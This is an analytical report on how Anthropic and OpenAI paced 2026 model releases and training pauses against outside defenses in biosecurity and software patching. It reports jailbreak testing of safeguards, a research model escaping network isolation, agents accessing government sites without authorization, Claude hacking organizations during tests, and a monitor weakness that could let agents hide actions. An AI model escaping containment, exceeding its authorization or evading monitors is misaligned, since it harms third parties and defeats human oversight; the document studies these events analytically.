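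In the same report, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. It concluded that its models might give significant help to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepted that replacing experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. He argued that companies should need much better grounds for changing such rules than they currently do, especially when a pending event prompts the change. MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also encouraged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to commission independent risk assessments.

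The new wording makes it easier for Anthropic to release a model that helps skilled attackers. But it compares the model with human experts, so better vaccines or DNA screening would not affect whether a model meets the standard.

### What OpenAI has given and asked for

OpenAI has campaigned for stronger biodefense since 2025. In its June post that year, it called for better screening of DNA orders, earlier detection of new pathogens, infrastructure that can withstand biological threats, and investment in biosecurity. It also announced a July summit for government researchers and nonprofits.

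Since then, OpenAI has contributed mainly by giving access to its models. In April 2026, it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research. On May 29, it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted researchers and government agencies the model for free, according to the Miami Herald. OpenAI also promised, in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, to help developers launch tools for uses such as outbreak modeling, early detection and screening.

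The program contributes to society's defenses, but it also releases a powerful biology model more widely. OpenAI limits the danger through trusted access, under which it chooses the institutions, monitors their use and can withdraw permission. If the defenders use the model well, more access leads to better protection, as OpenAI hoped when it released GPT-2 in stages.

On June 4, 2026, OpenAI set out a broader strategy in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*. It plans to support work on vaccines and drugs, early warning, diagnosis and emergency response, and to measure whether this work helps. OpenAI argues that societies need to use AI to strengthen their defenses faster than AI adds to the danger. But it does not promise to slow down if defenses fall behind, or say that it would release more if they got ahead.

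One reason may be that OpenAI sees these defenses mainly as protection against other people's models. In 2025 it justified its proposals by saying that "not all organizations will take the same precautions". In 2026 it wanted trusted partners to build defenses before "less responsible actors" could misuse similar abilities. If that is the purpose, better biodefense makes up for weak safeguards elsewhere, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to relax its own. OpenAI says effective safeguards, rigorous testing and a clear understanding of the risk allow it to speed up beneficial uses of AI in biology.

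OpenAI's gpt-oss study had come closer to making the connection in August 2025, when it called for a more resilient society. But the study was about open models, whereas the biodefense plan relies on access that OpenAI can narrow or withdraw.

### The unsettled rules on DNA screening

If better defenses make developers bolder, weaker defenses should make them more cautious. DNA screening offers a rough test. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace, within 90 days, the federal framework for screening DNA orders paid for with federal research money. The order left the framework's future unsettled. Harvard's Belfer Center has since written that DNA screening "does not bind the full private market" and that outbreak detection remains "too reactive".

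Although Anthropic tightened its protections in the same month as the order and OpenAI did so two months later, the timing may not mean that they were responding to it. Both companies explained their decisions by what their models might soon be able to do. Anthropic had raised the possibility of stricter protections in February, before the order, when it released Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI mentioned the order in June as something that stronger screening could build on, and it did not say that the review had made the world less safe.

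The test is weak in one respect, because putting a rule under review is a smaller change than abolishing it, and DNA suppliers can keep screening orders voluntarily. A company might reasonably wait for the new rules before reacting.

The events of 2026 are more informative because by then Anthropic was adjusting its biology filter every few months. It broadened the filter in June because its model had become more capable and narrowed it in August because its classifier had improved. If the gaps in DNA screening had weighed heavily in either decision, the August announcement would have been a natural place to mention them, since Anthropic explained there at length why it still had to be careful.

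Stronger screening of DNA orders could still lead Anthropic to allow more later, most likely for the virology and molecular design requests that Fable 5 still passes to another model. Anthropic wants to give researchers those abilities and withholds them only because of what an attacker might do. If suppliers screened every DNA order, some of those requests would become less dangerous even if the classifier stayed the same.

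## Claude Mythos Preview: withheld in April 2026, released in June

Anthropic's biology filters limited what people could ask of models that were already on sale. With hacking, the company went further and withheld a finished model from general sale. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to organizations that build or protect important software. Nine weeks later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Between those dates, it published figures on how many software flaws the defenders had found and fixed, so the release date can be compared with their progress.

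### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement gives three examples. A flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary account into full control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

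In its safety report on the model, Anthropic gave the "large increase in capabilities" as the reason for not releasing it generally. Anthropic's written policy has no threshold for hacking and did not require the company to withhold the model on those grounds.

The danger depended on the state of the world's software as well as on the model's capability. Anthropic feared that attackers would exploit "the many existing flaws in the world's most important software", and they could do much less with the same model if that software were sound. Better-patched software could therefore, in principle, have made Anthropic less cautious.

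Anthropic called its program for defenders Project Glasswing. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and a public report within 90 days on what it had learned. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

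Anthropic's stated condition for a general release was progress on its own safeguards, not the defenders' success. The safeguards had to detect and block the model's most dangerous answers, and Anthropic planned to try new ones first on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. It also wrote that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months. A promise to wait until the defenders had finished could have kept the model off the market for years.

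### What the defenders found

About 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

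Anthropic meanwhile ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6 percent were real but only 62.4 percent deserved the high or critical rating.

Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Someone had to reproduce each flaw, check that nobody had already fixed it, and write a report before a maintainer could design a patch. Anthropic wrote that security work used to be limited by how quickly people could find flaws and was now limited by how quickly they could verify, report and patch them. Several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and users then had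 to install the patches.

Anthropic thought that once models can find and exploit flaws easily, every week between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its patch becomes riskier. It described the period of rapid discovery and slow patching as a new risk in itself. But the reason it gave for still withholding such models from the public was that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

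### What changed in the first week of June

On June 2, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, would join Project Glasswing. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company repeated that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet.

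Seven days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and called its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release". The condition was the same as in April, but Anthropic had changed its view of whether it had met the condition.

The two statements are easier to reconcile given that Anthropic gave up precision. On June 2, it wrote that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, because the same hacking skills serve attackers and defenders. The safeguards it launched on June 9 were imprecise by design. As with biology, classifiers passed suspect requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, including many that Anthropic knew were probably harmless. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, calling the approach "deliberately more conservative".

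The work was also well advanced by June 2. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of people working on the problem. Outside testers had been attacking the safeguards for weeks. The June 2 statement may have reflected tests that were still under way, or been slightly out of date when Anthropic published it.

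The company supported its new judgment with several figures, including that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure mostly reflects the inconvenience to users, since it includes harmless requests that the classifiers caught and doesn't count dangerous requests that they missed.

The test against determined attackers is more informative. Outsiders competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak for hacking. Suppose testers find such a jailbreak at random after an average of *T* hours of work. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1000/*T*), which is below 5 percent if *T* is less than about 330. So the test makes it unlikely that a universal jailbreak takes less than 330 hours to find on average. Ten skilled attackers working full time would put in 330 hours in under a week.

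The calculation assumes that real attackers are about as good as the testers and that nobody interferes with them, but Anthropic planned to interfere. It expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, and aimed to make the search slow and expensive enough for its monitors to detect attempts while they were under way. To support this, it began keeping all customer traffic on these models for 30 days, a change that it said had real drawbacks with its business customers.

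Other results were mixed. One outside partner made single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. To its credit, Anthropic reported this itself, but a company with a stricter standard for "robust enough" could have waited for the institute to finish testing.

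Anthropic upgraded the Glasswing partners, who work on defense, to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards. The June release therefore kept the dangerous ability restricted, provided the safeguards on Fable 5 held.

### How many flaws maintainers had patched by June 9

Anthropic did not update its public count between May 22 and the release, so the exact number of flaws patched by then is not publicly known. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures as they stood the day after Anthropic posted them. The company had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6 percent. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws, or 14 percent. A week after the release, eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability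 Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) still used the count of 97.

About five months into the project, the dashboard showed 421 patches. If maintainers had worked at a steady rate from late May, they would have finished roughly 150 by the release on June 9, fewer than one in ten of the flaws they had been told about.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reviewed the project on the day Fable 5 came out, when Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws listed only 27 as fixed. His *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that, at the pace so far, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all the flaws the model had flagged, not counting the time to repair them. He noted that not every candidate would be confirmed. He also found that only ten undisclosed flaws had passed the 90 days that Anthropic's policy normally gives maintainers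 before it publishes details. Nearly all maintainers were therefore still within that period, though 168 more flaws were due to pass the 90-day mark within a month.

The backlog grew after the release. The table compares the May count with the one Anthropic (2026) posted on November 2, which also includes flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
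|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled. A patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic does not track installations.

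These figures probably make the defense look somewhat weaker than it was. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the flaws Anthropic reported without checking will turn out not to be real. Companies that repair their own code can also move faster than volunteers. Business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a tool based on Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not publish a patch count for the 10,000 serious flaws its Glasswing partners found, most of which may be in software the partners control. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* reported that only 14 percent of those 10,000 had patches, but that percentage applies to the 530 serious open-source flaws.

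Anthropic did not wait for the defense to work. It named patching as the bottleneck on May 22, then released Fable 5 18 days later without mentioning how the patching was going. Its announcement praised Glasswing's work on critical software as a benefit of such models, but did not argue that this work had made a public release safe.

That is consistent with the condition Anthropic had set in April. According to Anthropic, the number of unpatched flaws mattered less because Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from getting the ability to exploit them. But unpatched flaws would matter a great deal if the safeguards failed, and a more cautious company might have wanted the flaws patched as well. Anthropic has treated the restricted versions similarly. On October 6, with most reported flaws still open, it announced a larger program that gives vetted security professionals its most capable models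 with fewer blocks on hacking requests. Security teams apply for one of three levels of access based on the work they do.

### Rival explanations for the dates

Anthropic's aim of giving defenders a head start explains much of its decision to withhold the model in April. It said it wanted defenders to use these abilities before attackers had them, and it spent money and scarce computing power on giving them access. The defenders made good use of the nine weeks. But the head start doesn't explain why the general release came in June. Anthropic never said how long it should last or what the defenders should have achieved by the end of it, and the 90-day report it had promised was not due until early July. On June 2, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced hacking tools, while about 200 organizations had Mythos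 Preview or were about to get it. The Next Web also notes that unauthorized users had already gained access once despite the restrictions.

OpenAI gave investors another explanation for the delay, saying that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer such a large model widely. Adepu reports this claim in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* and finds it too simple. OpenAI is a competitor and had an interest in making Anthropic's caution look like weakness, but some of Anthropic's own choices support the claim. Anthropic charged participants $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text that models process) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50, or 60 percent less, which suggests that the newer model was much cheaper to run. Anthropic also included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks at first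 and said it would restore access when it had enough capacity.

A shortage of chips limits how much a company can sell, though, and doesn't have to determine who can buy. Anthropic could have offered Mythos Preview to anyone at its high price and let the price hold down demand. Instead, it chose customers by how much critical software they maintained. The shortage may have reduced the sales Anthropic gave up by being cautious in April, because it could not have served the whole public anyway. But the shortage explains the limits on subscriptions after June 9 better than it explains the earlier decision to exclude the public.

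The security expert Bruce Schneier was more skeptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He thought there was "something fishy" about the data because defenders had patched almost none of the flaws and Anthropic would not publish details.

The later evidence partly supports him. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers had given those ratings to 51.3 percent of the same flaws. The dashboard listed 421 patches when the ledger showed 202. Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received five reports from Mythos, of which one described a real vulnerability.

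Other evidence suggests that the danger was not just a sales pitch. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks. Mozilla made 271 repairs as a result of its trial. Anthropic could reasonably withhold a product for safety and also enjoy the publicity, and an outsider cannot separate the two motives from the events of April alone. A marketing motive also explains little about the timing, since a dramatic release would have attracted attention in May or in August.

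Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Anthropic says its safeguards separated the useful abilities from the dangerous ones. Stratechery finds the company's actions understandable for economic reasons and thinks it is unusual mainly in how it justifies them. Both explanations can be true, since the model's commercial value gave Anthropic a strong reason to build safeguards quickly and to accept imperfect ones. Anthropic also doubled its safeguards team, which shows that it spent resources on removing the obstacle it had named. That is the best evidence that safeguards, and not some other factor, were holding back the release in May.

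Finally, Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Three months later, OpenAI declared its model Astra Critical for hacking, so the forecast was roughly right, or a little slow, for at least one rival.

Anthropic used the forecast to argue that defenders had to hurry, but the forecast also weakens the case for a long delay. If rivals were 6 to 12 months behind and the backlog would take more than two years just to report, rivals would have caught up before the patches were finished. Waiting for the patches would then have lost Anthropic its lead without protecting the public in the meantime. A developer that expects rivals to catch up soon will respond to outside defenses only if they can improve quickly, so slow defenses would barely affect its pace even if it cared about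 them. Anthropic did not make this argument on June 9.

### The US government takes Fable 5 off the market

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model.

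The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The administration was concerned that hostile groups could get around the safeguards. Restricting foreigners would not have stopped an American from using the same method, so the order's scope probably reflects the legal powers available to the government.

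Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons, writing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". The government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a product, nobody in the industry could launch a new model.

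Anthropic's argument about marginal risk is convincing for the bypass that Amazon found, but weaker as an answer to what the government feared. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 has the strongest hacking abilities of any model in the world. A universal jailbreak would give an attacker those abilities, and Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find one. An official worried about this could accept every fact in Anthropic's statement and still want stronger safeguards first. But the same worry would apply to any company that puts safeguards around a very capable model, which is Anthropic's point when it says that nobody could meet the recall standard.

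Neither side publicly discussed how much of the world's software was still open to attack. That was relevant to both arguments, because a jailbroken model does less damage where defenders have already patched the flaws it finds.

The government lifted the order in stages. On June 26, it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies that it trusted resume using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. It removed the remaining controls on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

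Anthropic also agreed to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint work. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily other people could discover the trick. None of these directly measures how well defended the likely targets are, though the scale reserves its most severe class for cases such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

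The company had business reasons to settle. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that it was preparing to go public after investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and that the risk of the government switching off its products threatened that plan. Bove also cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

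*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said Anthropic had agreed, in return for the lifting of restrictions, to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

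OpenAI faced similar pressure that month. At the government's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners and postponed the full public launch. Sam Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". An executive order from early June had already set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

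For those weeks in June, the government decided when the public could use the most capable American models. The companies had lost one of Hedlund's four conditions for risk compensation, control, so their actions in that period don't show how they would have responded to better defenses. Officials could in principle compensate in their place by allowing earlier releases once critical software was more secure. None of Lutnick's conditions, as Sobhan reports them, mentioned how secure that software was.

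## OpenAI's Astra and the training pauses of 2026

OpenAI also began to reserve its models' hacking abilities for people it trusted. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High for hacking and started a trusted access program for security defenders. It expanded the program in April, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Members of Daybreak Blue, a tier of OpenAI's Daybreak program, can use a model for advanced security work that the ordinary version blocks.

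OpenAI's public statements describe helping defenders as a purpose of releasing models, because so much software is still broken. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. In September, OpenAI called this help "a central pillar of our safety approach". Neither statement sets a level of security that banks, hospitals or software makers must reach before OpenAI releases a model.

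If OpenAI waited for defenders, better defenses would bring its releases forward, a form of risk compensation. But if it releases models to help defenders, poor defenses are a reason to release sooner, at least to vetted users. The timing of the April expansion doesn't settle OpenAI's motive, because Mythos Preview both made the danger to the world's software more obvious and introduced the same security teams to a rival's product.

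### How Astra reached the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

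OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data included some of the material, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text. It also found and used two flaws unknown to V8's maintainers.

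Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and in both it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a complete attack. This was the only part of OpenAI's assessment affected by the state of outside systems, because the result depended partly on how well other companies had built their software. But OpenAI used that software only to measure Astra, and did not say it would reconsider the rating once the makers had repaired the flaws. On September 1 it was still reporting the two V8 flaws to the maintainers.

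OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on the same day it announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. Its rule about halting development applies to Critical models, but during the 25 days when OpenAI was still strengthening the safeguards, Astra was officially a model that might be Critical. OpenAI did slow Astra's development in that period, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes as a requirement of the policy. The late designation therefore probably made little practical difference. But OpenAI has not yet had to apply its rule to a model it had already designated Critical and could not yet make safe.

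### What OpenAI paused, and what it waited for

OpenAI immediately restricted its research models' ability to run code and reach the internet after the Hugging Face break-in in July, which happened during a test of OpenAI agents' hacking skills. On August 7, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and the training process rewards its successes. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run and many smaller projects were still on hold. The company wrote that meeting its new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

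OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. OpenAI's September 1 post puts more weight on the incident, describing the two-week pause as following the break-in and as a way to harden the systems used for training. Both accounts can be true if the break-in exposed a weakness that Astra's skills would have made more dangerous. Fortune notes that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

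OpenAI set these conditions for resuming the paused work:

- **Isolation.** Any project that runs code written by a model needs a stronger barrier around it. Riskier projects must stay off the internet even if one layer of protection fails.
- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors must watch all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, they must watch every use of tools. OpenAI conceded that its earlier monitoring had not covered all such work.
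- **Response.** When monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- **Behavior.** Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and that its models behaved as intended.

Releasing Astra required further work on the risks that malicious users could use it to develop attacks and that it could do damage on its own without permission.

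None of these conditions concerned outside systems, and OpenAI did not say it was waiting for browser makers to fix their products or for hospitals to install patches. It restarted the largest run on August 28, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, and began releasing Astra on September 3.

Outsiders can't tell how demanding the conditions were, because OpenAI published no figure for how much evidence of good behavior would be enough and decided for itself when it had met them. In test results OpenAI published, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On its own, that would be weak protection against a patient attacker. If each of five attempts had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 36 percent of the time. An attacker would also have to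 get past OpenAI's conversation classifiers and its monitoring of suspicious accounts.

OpenAI also based a test on the July break-in, with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, attacked the decoys in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test itself after an incident that had embarrassed it, and a model that ignores one kind of decoy may still behave badly in other situations.

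OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after its first warning. Anthropic had taken 63 days between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5, and defenders had used the restricted model in the meantime. OpenAI instead planned to give Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers first, and to Daybreak Blue members after the launch. It therefore gave most defenders little head start, and relied on Astra's safeguards to keep attackers from using the public version.

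### A second escape and a shelved model

Those safeguards applied to Astra's users, but OpenAI's protections for its own research soon failed again. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20 because a research model had got through its network isolation. The largest run had restarted 23 days earlier. OpenAI gave those dates in a safety document on November 18, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). It had also recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without authorization. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

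OpenAI resumed training on October 1. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, OpenAI tightened its security and barred internet access because the research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found, which it had not known about.

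In Trammell's model, a developer that overestimates a protection takes more risk than it means to. OpenAI seems to have overestimated its own isolation in August. METR and Redwood Research, an organization that evaluates AI safety, also reported on October 22 that in a review earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

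The September tests also turned up a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by many websites. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in their code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about it. The pause therefore improved defenses outside OpenAI.

The Brotli flaw also suggests a way that outside defenses could affect a developer's pace. OpenAI builds its barriers partly from other people's software, so fewer flaws in that software could let OpenAI meet its own isolation standard sooner and resume training earlier. There is no sign that the Brotli repair determined the restart date, though, and OpenAI did not disclose the flaw publicly until October 23.

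During the pause, OpenAI also announced, on September 28, that it would not yet release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the model it had launched that month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when something goes wrong, but such an agent may also find a way around a restriction. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model, so the improvement in alignment evidently did not carry over automatically to the next version.

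OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17 for professional use and for developers to build into other products, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers had waited seven weeks for a newer version after the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had a similar problem. In July, it announced that Claude had hacked three organizations, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Exame reports that the company tightened its rules for such tests and temporarily suspended some that gave its models internet access.

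On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a sequel to his September essay calling on the industry to slow down. He announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January 2027, at least six weeks later than planned. The delay, Anthropic's most expensive, was meant to give the company time to improve alignment and better protect its models' parameters against theft. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

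Besides delaying the training, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also begun replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, so it responded to weak outside software partly by depending on it less. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic will postpone the training further if it judges in January that the improvements are insufficient. Smaller research projects are continuing.

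Anthropic also slowed some work on models it had already trained. It is holding back the general release of some newer ones, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the setbacks "costly delays". It is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, but it can use it for security and safety research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. This gives human researchers time to study the new model before it helps to build another.

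Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a reasonable objection to Anthropic's account. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the training begin, so the public has only Anthropic's word for both. Anthropic had also listed its shares on November 19, eleven days before the essay, and might have wanted to look responsible. Meanwhile, it kept launching products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

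Tech Trenches also supplies the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26 already listed a decision to delay pre-training by more than a month among the risks to investors, and a false statement there could have had legal consequences. The blog also reports that Amodei estimated in October that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, another six-week delay would use up half of that lead. Shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence about whether the delay harmed Anthropic, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

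### Which risks slowed the developers

These delays cost developers money, took up staff time and reduced their lead over rivals, so developers become more cautious in response to some of the risks they perceive. The table lists the risk behind each decision and the change the developer wanted before continuing.

| Decision in 2026 | Risk | What the developer waited for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest run until August 28 | Models acting without permission during training | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and evidence of good behavior |
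| OpenAI delays Astra until September 3 | Attackers using Astra, and Astra acting on its own | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation from September 20 to October 1 | A research model reaching the internet | Blocked internet access and tests of the barriers |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorized behavior by the model | A model that met its safety criteria |
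| Anthropic moves pre-training to January 2027 | Theft of its models' parameters, and misaligned models | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic holds back some newer models | Misuse by customers | Better misuse classifiers |

In every row, the developer waited for an improvement it could make itself. The companies were considering the outside world, since most of the harm would have fallen on other people, but they looked to their own protections to reduce it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) states that whether criminals can misuse an AI system "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them". Yet Anthropic had argued in April that Mythos Preview was dangerous partly because the world's software had so many flaws, and its partners had been repairing that software ever since.

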